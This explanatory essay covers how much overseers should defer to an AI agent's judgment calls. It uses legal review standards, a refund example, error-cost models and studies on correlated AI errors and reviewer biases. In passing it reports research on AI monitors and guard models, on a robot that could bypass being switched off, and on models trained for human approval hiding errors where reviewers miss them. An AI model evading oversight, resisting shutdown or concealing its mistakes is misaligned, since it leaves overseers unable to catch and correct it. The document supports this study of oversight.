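# How much overseers should defer to an AI's judgment calls

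## What a judgment call is and how strictly it can be reviewed

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists three parts: a model that interprets instructions and picks the next step, tools through which the agent gathers information or acts, and guardrails that limit what it may do. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and approve payments, and much of that work involves questions that nobody settled in advance. The *overseer* is the person or AI that reviews an agent's decisions and can overturn them. *Deference* means letting a decision stand even though the overseer might have decided differently. An overseer needs to defer enough to avoid redoing the agent's work, but not so much that nobody catches its bad decisions.

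Refund approval is a common example of agent work, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists it among tasks that need "nuanced judgment". Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop that sells outdoor gear. The shop refunds faulty goods within a year of purchase but excludes "ordinary wear". A customer sends photographs of a pair of $140 boots bought eight months ago. The tread is well worn, and one sole is peeling off. The agent refuses the refund.

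The policy does not settle whether a sole that comes off after eight months of steady walking is a fault or ordinary wear. Two experienced shop assistants could look at the same photographs and disagree. The refusal is therefore a *judgment call*, a decision that the instructions do not settle and that competent, informed reviewers could disagree about.

### Why instructions leave room

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study comparing AI models' legal judgments with people's, gives the example of a 45 mph speed limit. A standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care, leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as compliance. "Ordinary wear" is a standard. The shop could replace it with a rule, such as no refunds once the tread is under two millimetres, and the agent would have much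 less to decide. But the rule would also deny refunds to customers with worn tread whose boots fell apart for unrelated reasons.

Even a well-drafted policy leaves some cases unsettled. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares AI models with judges, cites two handicaps that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart blamed for this: people who write rules do not know all the facts that will come up, and they have not fully worked out what they want. Whoever wrote the shop's policy had probably never pictured glue failing on a hard-worn boot, and if asked about it, they might not have known whether a happy customer mattered more to them than $140. On Hart's account, when rules and precedents do not settle a case, a judge has to balance competing interests. Caputo argues that AI models now do much the same.

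Ranking the rules does not remove the problem either. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are strictly ranked, and the first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary elevator under these laws. The scenario included a deadly virus, a lockdown, and a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. The model locked them in and later let them out, saying that holding them now risked more harm than good, so both decisions depended on how it interpreted "harm".

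Some of the room for judgment is deliberate. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic grants that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But it argues that rules often don't cover unforeseen situations and can do damage when a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. Anyone who chooses judgment over rules for these reasons can't identify violations as easily and needs another way to review the results.

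### Judgment calls and checkable mistakes

Suppose the agent had refused the boots because it counted fourteen months since purchase instead of eight. Nobody should defer to that count, because anyone can work out the right number from the date on the receipt.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) distinguishes judgment calls from checkable questions, which a fixed procedure over stated facts can answer exactly, with no interpretation or weighing of degree. One requirement can contain both. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, whether it met the deadline can be calculated from two timestamps, but whether a conflict is "material" calls for judgment. The distinction doesn't depend on difficulty, since a check can be tedious and a judgment call can be obvious to any reader.

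Rhodes, who works for the company Confidential Core AI, tested whether AI can do this sorting by giving four models 832 conditions from sources that included the EU AI Act, US financial guidance and the rules of a working AI agent. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On regulatory text kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. On the agent's own rules all four tended to call judgment calls checkable, and GPT-4o did so for 71% of them. That figure comes from only 24 conditions, and another AI assigned their "true" labels, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. An agent's rules often look mechanical, with conditions named like database fields. Mistaking a judgment call for a mechanical check is worrying because nobody then applies any judgment to it. In the disclosure example, a script would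 clear every document that mentions a conflict at all.

### How much room researchers have found

The most direct measurement comes from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). They studied alignment data, which consists of pairs of chatbot replies in which a human annotator has marked the better one so that developers can train models on the choice. They had GPT-4o score each pair separately under each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", giving +1 if the principle favours the first reply, −1 if it favours the second, and 0 if it favours neither. Each pair then falls into one of three categories.

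- **Consensus:** at least one principle has a non-zero score and no two scores have opposite signs. The principles settle the matter.
- **Conflict:** at least two scores have opposite signs. Between "take an aspirin" and "see a doctor", helpfulness favours the first reply and referring people to experts favours the second.
- **Indifference:** every score is 0, and no principle on the list can explain the annotator's choice.

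In two widely used datasets, principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favored neither option, so annotators had a free choice in more than just the conflicting pairs.

Annotators also departed from the principles when the principles agreed. Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus, and they found this in 28.9% of consensus pairs in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because the 21 principles came from a separate project, so these annotators were not working from them, and the "consensus" is GPT-4o's reading of what each principle favours. (GPT-4o, tested as an annotator, went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when its choices are compared with its own readings.) *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would instead describe such cases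 as annotators misreading or ignoring the text. The difference matters to an overseer, who should correct a misreading but might well defer to a choice between open options.

AI judges disagree over written rules too. He and colleagues gave five models 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and asked whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in more than 85%. This is a loose measure of disagreement, because a single dissenter is enough to count.

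Rewording the rules helped a good deal. He and colleagues had one judge model apply five troublesome rules under twelve different methods of interpretation, and scored the disagreement from 0 (all readings agree) to 1 (an even split). When "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. But a rule can lose some of its meaning when it is reworded for consistency. Another rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version required that they "not promote or condone" it, so a reply that doesn't mention torture passes only the new version. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change.

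*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports how three leading models, acting as overseers, judged 5,000 replies against OpenAI's published specification for its models. Any two of them agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. One reply offered a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 passed it because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because of the omission. The paper's scenarios were designed to force such trade-offs, so everyday requests should produce less disagreement. Still, the example shows that an overseer's dissent is weak evidence that the agent erred, because another overseer using the same specification might have sided with the agent.

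*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is the closest of these studies to an agent's daily work. Three computer-science students considered 156 situations in which an agent was about to act, and said whether it should go ahead, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79. In a separate test with explicit written policies, three AI models scored between 97.3% and 100%, so the difficulty lies mainly in cases without a settled answer rather than in following rules.

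People and models disagree about which cases are unsettled. In one case, a user had asked only for a review of tomorrow's calendar, and the agent was about to move a meeting. The models treated the lack of a request to move it as close to a prohibition, but across cases of this type, slightly more than half of the students' votes were for going ahead.

### The levels of review

Courts have long faced this problem, because appeals judges review decisions they might have made differently. The Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western United States, publishes an outline of its standards of review. The first three levels in the table below come from appellate review, and the table runs from strictest to most lenient.

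| Level | The overseer overturns the decision if... | Legal origin |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-decision | the overseer would have decided otherwise | *De novo* review, which appeals courts apply to questions of law |
| Reversal for clear error | the overseer is firmly convinced that it is a mistake | Appeals courts' review of a trial judge's findings of fact |
| Reasonableness review | it falls outside the range a competent decision-maker could have chosen | Review of trial judges for "abuse of discretion", and of government agencies for "arbitrary and capricious" action |
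| Bad-faith check | the agent was dishonest, exceeded its authority or pursued some other goal | The business judgment rule, which protects company directors who act honestly and on an informed basis |
| No review | (never) | Decisions that US law commits entirely to an agency's discretion |

Now the boots. Suppose the overseer looks at the photographs, thinks on balance that bad glue is to blame, and would have paid.

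Under full re-decision that is enough, and the customer gets the $140. The reviewer gives the agent's answer no weight and proceeds, in the Ninth Circuit's words, "as if no decision previously had been rendered".

Under the clear-error test, the overseer upholds the refusal because they think bad glue is the more likely explanation but aren't firmly convinced. They would overturn it if the agent had described the seam as worn through when the photograph plainly showed the seam intact and the glue dried out.

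Under reasonableness review, a decision stands if it falls within the range of acceptable answers, even if it isn't the best one. A competent refunds clerk could have refused a refund on boots with tread that worn, so the refusal stands again. A reviewer would overturn it if the agent had reasoned that "any boot worn outdoors shows ordinary wear", since on that reading the shop would hardly ever refund a boot.

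In a bad-faith check, the overseer asks whether the agent opened the photographs it reported examining, whether it had authority over claims of this size, and whether it was applying the policy or just trying to keep the refund total down. The overseer hardly considers the boots themselves. The customer gets nothing if the record is clean, and with no review would get nothing even if the record showed a problem.

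Clear error and reasonableness are similar standards, and courts mostly use the first for facts and the second for choices. An overseer reviewing a single refund might recompute the purchase date outright, check the agent's account of the photographs for clear error, and ask only whether its judgment about whether the damage is ordinary wear was reasonable. The Ninth Circuit cites *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a Supreme Court copyright case, for the same technique of splitting a mixed question into parts and reviewing each by its own standard. It also notes that judges sometimes decline to choose a standard because the result would be the same under any of them.

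### Two ways for a review to go wrong

Suppose the shop sends the boots to the manufacturer, who finds a bad batch of glue. At every level of review except full re-decision, the overseer has then let a wrong decision stand, which is a *wrongful acceptance*. If the manufacturer finds instead that the customer dried the boots on a radiator, the agent was right to refuse, and the overseer who paid has overturned a right decision, which is a *wrongful override*. Stricter review gives the overseer more chances to prevent wrongful acceptances but also more chances to commit wrongful overrides, so the best level depends on how often the agent and the overseer are each right and how much harm each error does.

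In research on people who take advice from AI, *over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means not following it when it is right.

For many judgment calls, there is never a manufacturer's report or similar evidence to show whether the call was right. Reviewers can then judge a call wrong only against a stated reference, such as the majority view of several competent reviewers. Pochampally uses the majority labels of three students as a reference but sensibly doesn't treat them as the truth, since each student agreed with the other two on only about 74% to 80% of the situations. An agent that disagrees with such a reference a quarter of the time may be doing no worse than another competent person would.

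Full re-decision also assumes that the overseer can decide the matter, but few people can check ten thousand lines of code in an afternoon. *Scalable oversight* is the supervision of AI whose work the overseer cannot fully check unaided. One approach is *debate*, in which two AIs argue for different answers before a judge who may know less than they do. In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer, and in open consultancy it chooses that answer itself. A *reviewer model* is a separate AI that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions. *Routing* uses a signal, such as the agent's stated confidence, to choose which decisions go to another decision-maker. Confidence is a good signal only if the agent has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To test an overseer, the shop can plant a *seeded error*, a refund decision it knows to be bad,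 among the day's real ones and see whether the overseer catches it.

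## Working out which level of review causes the least harm from errors

Suppose the outdoor shop's agent approves or denies 1,000 refund claims and gets 92% of them right. The overseer, deciding the same claims alone, would get 85% right. These figures are invented, and a later section covers measured accuracies. Suppose also that every claim has a right answer and that the agent and the overseer err independently, so a claim the agent got wrong is no harder for the overseer than any other.

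With no review, the agent's 80 errors stand. Under full re-decision, the overseer's answer replaces the agent's every time.

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right (920) | 782 | 138 |
| Agent wrong (80) | 68 | 12 |

The overseer corrects 68 of the 80 errors, leaves the other 12 wrong, and changes 138 right decisions to wrong ones. Errors rise from 80 to 150 because the shop has in effect replaced a decision-maker who is right 92% of the time with one who is right 85% of the time.

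*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, the person can do better by always following it. It is then unclear why the person should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. But an overseer can still be useful if some errors do more harm than others, or if the overseer can tell which disagreements are worth acting on.

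### The override rule

The overseer disagrees with the agent on 206 claims (68 + 138), and the agent is wrong on 68 of them, or 33%. An overseer who disagrees with the agent and knows nothing else about the claim should therefore think the agent is about twice as likely to be right as wrong.

Overriding may still make sense if letting a wrong decision stand is much worse than overturning a right one. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *A* the cost of a wrongful acceptance and *O* the cost of a wrongful override. Letting the decision stand costs *p* × *A* on average, and overturning it costs (1 − *p*) × *O*. So the overseer should override when

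*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O*

Here *A* must be more than 138/68 (about 2) times *O*. By the same rule, the overseer should override when *p* is above 1/(1 + *A*/*O*).

Doctors use a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to AI models that help allocate donor kidneys. If wrongly taking a kidney out of the usual sequence of offers does half as much harm as wrongly keeping it in, the kidney should stay in sequence only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

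For refunds, the cost ratio depends on what the agent decided. Say that refusing a deserving customer costs the shop $350 in lost business, while paying an undeserving one costs $140. When the agent has refused, a wrongful acceptance costs 2.5 times as much as a wrongful override, so overturning every refusal the overseer disagrees with is better than overturning none. When the agent has paid, the ratio is only 0.4, and the overseer should not overturn payments on mere disagreement. (This assumes that the agent is equally reliable in both directions.)

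Which decision-maker is better can also depend on how harmful each type of error is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges with a risk score used before trial. For predicting whether defendants would fail to appear in court, the judges' decisions were preferable when a false alarm was considered at least 1.63 times as harmful as a miss.

### Overturning only clear errors

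Suppose the overseer switches to reasonableness review and overturns only the 33 decisions that seem to fall outside what a competent clerk could have chosen. Of these, 24 are wrong and 9 are right. That leaves 80 − 24 + 9 = 65 errors, fewer than under no review or full re-decision.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal-detection problem. This approach from psychology separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Full re-decision catches 85% of the agent's errors and overturns 15% of its right decisions, while this reasonableness review catches 30% and overturns 1%. An overseer of much the same skill could produce both results by demanding stronger grounds for overturning a decision in the reasonableness review.

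The table shows the total cost of errors at each level, counting a wrongful override as 1.

| Cost of a wrongful acceptance | No review | Reasonableness review | Full re-decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 26 | 142 |
| 1 | 80 | 65 | 150 |
| 2.5 | 200 | 149 | 168 |
| 5 | 400 | 289 | 198 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 2,809 | 738 |

Once reasonableness review is available, a cost ratio of 2 no longer justifies full re-decision. Full re-decision corrects 44 more errors than reasonableness review but spoils 129 more right decisions, so it does less harm only when the ratio is above 2.9. The ratio for the $350 refusals is below that. Reasonableness review does less harm than no review at any ratio above about 0.4. These results assume that the overseer is good at spotting clear errors. An overseer who caught 9 errors and spoiled 24 right decisions would do more harm than good at equal costs.

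*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives that a worker will be right most often if they follow the AI whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's reliability. In the refund example, if both kinds of error do equal harm, an overseer should overturn a decision only when more than 92% sure of their own answer. If they are 97% sure, and are right 97% of the time when they feel that sure, the agent they disagree with has about a 74% chance of being wrong. The paper's model also predicts that workers who lose credit for relying on AI will reject some advice that would have made them more accurate. A manager who treats overrides as proof of diligence gives overseers the same incentive.

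The overseer's confidence should also depend on how much of the case they can see. *A Theory of Judicial Deference* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2015) models an appeals court that can read a contract but did not hear the witnesses, and a trial judge who knows both but may give the testimony too much weight. If the text is ambiguous, the appeals court should usually defer, because the case depends on the testimony. If the text clearly favours one side, the appeals court should overrule a judge who ruled for the other.

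Baker and Kornhauser score the text from 0 to 1 according to how strongly it supports the plaintiff. Their formula implies that even a judge known to ignore the text should get the final say when the score is between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.25, ruling on the text alone and deferring to this judge are each wrong a quarter of the time, and deferring works better closer to the middle. A refund overseer who sees only a summary of a long chat with the customer is in a similar position.

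### When the overseer shares the agent's blind spots

An overseer may tend to err on the same claims as the agent, for instance if both mistake failed glue for wear. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if they err independently), the share of cases that both get wrong is

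*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the agent errs on 8% of claims and the overseer on 15%, and their errors are uncorrelated, they share 12 errors per 1,000 claims. With a correlation of 0.3 they share 41, so the overseer catches only 39 of the agent's errors instead of 68. Full re-decision still leaves the overseer's own 150 errors, but the agent now agrees with more of them. Overriding on mere disagreement is justified only if missing an agent's error does at least 2.8 times as much harm as overriding a correct judgment, up from 2.0 times. Reasonableness review also becomes less effective, because the overseer doesn't see a shared mistake as a clear error.

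Shared errors are a serious problem when one AI reviews another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

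Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it.

These multiple-choice results don't transfer directly to refunds, where there are only two options. Two wrong answers are then always the same, so the relevant measure is how often both reviewers are wrong at once. Forecasting is a closer comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasting errors vary in size, so the figure can't be put directly into the formula. In the refund example, though, a correlation of 0.70 would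 mean that the overseer missed every one of the agent's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found that using an overseer from a different model family helped little. They tested 15 models on true and false claims using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

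The same fall in correlation would cut the shared refund errors from 47 to 37. Making the overseer as accurate as the agent, with the correlation still at 0.36, would cut them to 33 and more than halve the wrongful overrides. A shop choosing an AI overseer should therefore look at accuracy first.

Adding one reviewer that fails for different reasons is more useful than adding several of the same kind. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers auditors that each miss 10% of faults. Two independent auditors would together miss 1%, so if similar auditors all miss more than 1% for shared reasons, adding one independent auditor catches more faults than adding any number of similar ones. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because auditors find the same cases difficult.

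People may complement an AI better than another AI does. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), people and image classifiers labeled noisy photographs. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. Those were much older systems doing a visual task, so the result is only weak evidence about judgment calls by today's agents.

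### When harm can't be undone

Suppose the agent can also delete the accounts of customers it suspects of fraud. The shop can apologise for a wrong refusal and pay later, but it can't restore a deleted account. If a wrongful acceptance does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful override, the overseer should override whenever the agent has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. Full re-decision then causes by far the least harm (last row of the table), even though it still produces 150 errors.

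In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied the same 50-to-1 ratio to the worst actions of a coding agent, such as disguised commands to delete files. An AI guard scored the risk of 125 mostly difficult actions, and a threshold determined which ones went to a person. Judged by that ratio alone, the best policy was to send almost everything to the person. Turan chose the ratio, and a lower one would have let the guard approve more actions by itself.

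This argument works only if overriding the agent does little harm, as when an overseer postpones the deletion of an account for a day. But if the agent tries to disconnect a server from which an intruder is copying customer records, an overseer who wrongly blocks it also causes irreversible harm, and the ratio falls back towards 1.

### The price of time and delay

Review takes time even when it changes nothing. If each error of either kind costs $140, reasonableness review results in 15 fewer errors, which saves the shop $2.10 per decision. An overseer who earns $30 an hour can spend just over four minutes on each claim before the review costs more than it saves.

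The shop could review only some of the claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for the cost per action when an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread at all (*β* = 0), the shop should review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, it can be best to review only some actions. With *β* at 1.5 and *h* at 30% of *c*, reviewing about a fifth of the actions gives the lowest total of review costs and expected harm. The formula is only conceptual, and it assumes that a reviewed action does no harm, which greatly overstates the reliability of an overseer who is right 85%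 of the time.

People affected by decisions can help choose which ones to review. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that appeals reduce mistakes cheaply because litigants have information about which decisions were wrong, and the higher court hears only some cases. Similarly, customers with good claims would complain about a refusal. But customers who got money they weren't owed would keep quiet, so the shop would have to find those errors itself.

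Spending more time checking each claim has diminishing returns. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. In the model, each extra bit of checking effort raises the chance of catching an error by less. A tiny difference in checking ability can then change which option is best for the worker. That option may be bad for the employer, because the worker bears the effort of checking while the employer bears much of the loss from errors. Checking never spoils a right answer in this model, so the model probably makes extra checking look better than it is.

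Overseers also get tired. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gradually starts approving things without proper attention. When the guard sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that more review can be less safe, not how much review is too much for a particular organization.

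Holding decisions for review delays the right ones as well as the wrong ones. If holding each refund costs the shop $1.50 in calls from impatient customers, most of the $2.10 saving is gone even before paying the overseer. Rushing the overseer is a poor solution because, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes, frequent or time-pressured approval requests can make reviews worse. If the shop can reverse a decision, it can let the agent act at once and review the decision afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the user who delegated the task.

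### What the model leaves out

The model works only if every claim has a right answer, and the claim for the peeling boots may not have one. If competent assistants would split evenly over it, replacing a refusal with a payment doesn't correct an error. It takes time and makes the result depend on who was on duty. Full re-decision overturns many such decisions, while reasonableness review leaves them in place. When Turan had an AI label the 125 coding actions from different points of view, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Where the right answer eventually becomes known, Turan recommends measuring both decision-makers against it and using the better one.

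The model also assumes that the agent's accuracy stays at 92% whatever the overseer does. But human decision-makers respond to review. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of appeal makes them decide better. AI agents can also adapt to their reviewers, though not always for the better, as a later section explains.

Finally, the model assigns no value to human authority in itself. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that a patient or clinician must always be able to demand human review before a diagnosis takes effect, however well the system performs. The EU AI Act, as quoted in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), likewise requires that users be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" an AI's output. Overseers can have this power without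 always using it, as when the shop keeps the right to overturn any refund but lets nearly all of them stand.

There are also practical reasons to keep the power to override. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can either bypass human oversight or let a person switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, and the person is reasonably rational, the robot has an incentive to leave the switch working. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) limits this argument by showing that an ideal robot would obey every order only if the person were perfectly rational. When the person is fallible, a robot that always obeys does no better than that person, just as full re-decision leaves the shop with 150 errors. But the shop can't be certain that its agent is right 92% of the time, and without the power to override, it has no remedy if that estimate is wrong.

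### Is scalable oversight mainly a matter of cost and speed?

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) describes a case where people could understand any one of an AI's actions given enough time, but the AI takes too many for them to study each one. For example, a programmer given a week could probably tell whether an AI's change to a program contains a security hole, but nobody has a week for every change. Shlegeris argues that this case is more central to scalable oversight than the one people often picture, in which no human could understand the AI's actions.

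On this view, the main question is how much to spend per action, and one oversight technique is better than another if it catches subtler problems for the same money. Shlegeris distinguishes low throughput, where the overseer can't review enough actions, from high latency, where the reviews arrive too late. The argument is meant especially for early powerful AIs that are not much smarter than people. Shlegeris finds it implausible that an investigation using the project's whole budget would miss a dangerous action by such an AI, but very plausible that an investigation the project could routinely afford would miss it.

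If this is right, the overseer's 85% accuracy reflects having only four minutes per case. With an hour and a call to the manufacturer, accuracy might rise to 95%, and full re-decision would then leave 50 errors instead of 150. Spending that long on each case would be absurd for boots but sensible for deleting accounts.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt that money is always enough. It discusses AI agents that do safety research, where some tasks have no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. More review of such tasks may only make people more confident in the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until new experiments and a new theory changed their minds. The paper adds that training an AI to win human approval concentrates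 its remaining errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

The difficulty of oversight varies by task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled weaker AIs overseeing stronger ones in four kinds of game. With the same large gap in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in debate but only 10.0% when the overseer had to find hidden flaws in code, and both estimates fell further as the gap widened.

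Shlegeris's account fits refunds well, because someone can usually find out why a shoe's sole came off. It fits less well when the overseer must judge whether a body of research shows that an AI is safe. An organisation can find out which situation it is in by giving overseers ten times the usual time on a sample of decisions whose outcomes it already knows. If they become more accurate, it can improve oversight by allowing more time, but if they only become more confident, it needs a different method.

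## Deciding the matter again from scratch

In the refund example, an overseer who independently decides 1,000 claims agrees with the agent on 794 of them, and both are right on 782 of those. Agreement therefore raises the chance that a decision is right from 92% to 98.5%, but only if the overseer reached the answer without relying on the agent's.

Suppose instead that the overseer sees the agent's answer first and, on four claims out of five, goes along with it without really deciding. The overseer now catches about 14 of the agent's 80 errors instead of 68, and agreement raises the chance that a decision is right only to 93%. The shop still makes fewer errors than if the overseer decided every claim again (94 instead of 150), because the agent is the better decision-maker. But its records list about 960 decisions as confirmed by a person. Most of those confirmations added nothing, and the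 shop could have deferred to the agent without paying an overseer.

### How to run a full re-decision

For a single claim, a genuine re-decision has four steps.

1. The overseer gets the evidence the agent had: the photographs, the order date, the customer's messages and the policy. The agent's own summary is no substitute, because a summary that dwells on the worn tread already argues for refusal.
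2. The system hides the agent's answer and its reasons.
3. The overseer records a verdict, a sentence of explanation and how sure they are.
4. The overseer then sees the agent's answer. If the two differ, a rule that the shop fixed in advance settles what happens.

Under strict full re-decision, the overseer's verdict replaces the agent's. A shop with a very accurate agent might prefer to send disagreements to a second person who isn't told which answer came from the agent. Either way, the overseer shouldn't be able to change their recorded verdict after seeing the agent's. When the agent's reasons contain something the overseer missed, such as an earlier claim for the same boots, the overseer can record a second verdict beside the first. The shop can later count how often the agent changed people's minds and check whether it was right to.

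The AI's answer can be hard to hide from the overseer. If the overseer handles only complaints from customers who got no refund, they know that the agent refused every claim in the pile. The shop can fix this by mixing in claims that the agent paid. Even then, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confirmation Bias* that reviewers may be swayed by what they believe an AI would answer. Some other work can't be reviewed with the answer hidden. A program that an agent has written is itself the answer, so deciding again would mean writing it again.

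Appeals judges who review a question *de novo* have normally read the lower court's ruling, and the legal system relies on them to give it no weight. Experiments with AI advice suggest that people find this hard to do.

### Why seeing the answer first matters

*Anchoring* is the tendency of later judgments to stay close to the first figure or proposal. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article about experts following AI agents, compares it to a meeting where people adjust the first suggestion but rarely look for a different one.

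Experience doesn't seem to protect people from being swayed by a number they have already seen. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as it swayed the students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

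*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. In another study that The Transmitter describes, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers caught fewer of the difficult cancers with the computer's help. These are the readers a hospital would most want as overseers, though six is a small sample.

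*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Suppose the overseer opens the boots claim and reads "refused: ordinary wear". They check the tread and see that it is worn. They look for more wear and find scuffs on the toe, as they would on almost any boot after eight months. They now feel sure, but they haven't checked the glue. Spending another ten minutes on the claim might not help, because they might only find more scuffs.

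### An experiment with 20 minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could catch an AI's errors if they had plenty of time. They recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an artificial language.

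Participants first said how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After revising their estimates, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final estimates. The setup is a form of open consultancy, since the model chose which answer to argue for. The model also gave about half the participants six questions to look into when checking its answer.

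| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Participants without research guidance | 74% |
| Participants with research guidance | 73% |

The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research in total, and on average they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without reading it.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat in distinguishing them. But an overseer needs to become less confident in a wrong answer, not just gain less confidence in it.

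Their written explanations suggest why. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. But a layperson reading about surgery for 20 minutes often can't expect to recognise a mistake on seeing it, so not finding an objection is weak evidence that there is none.

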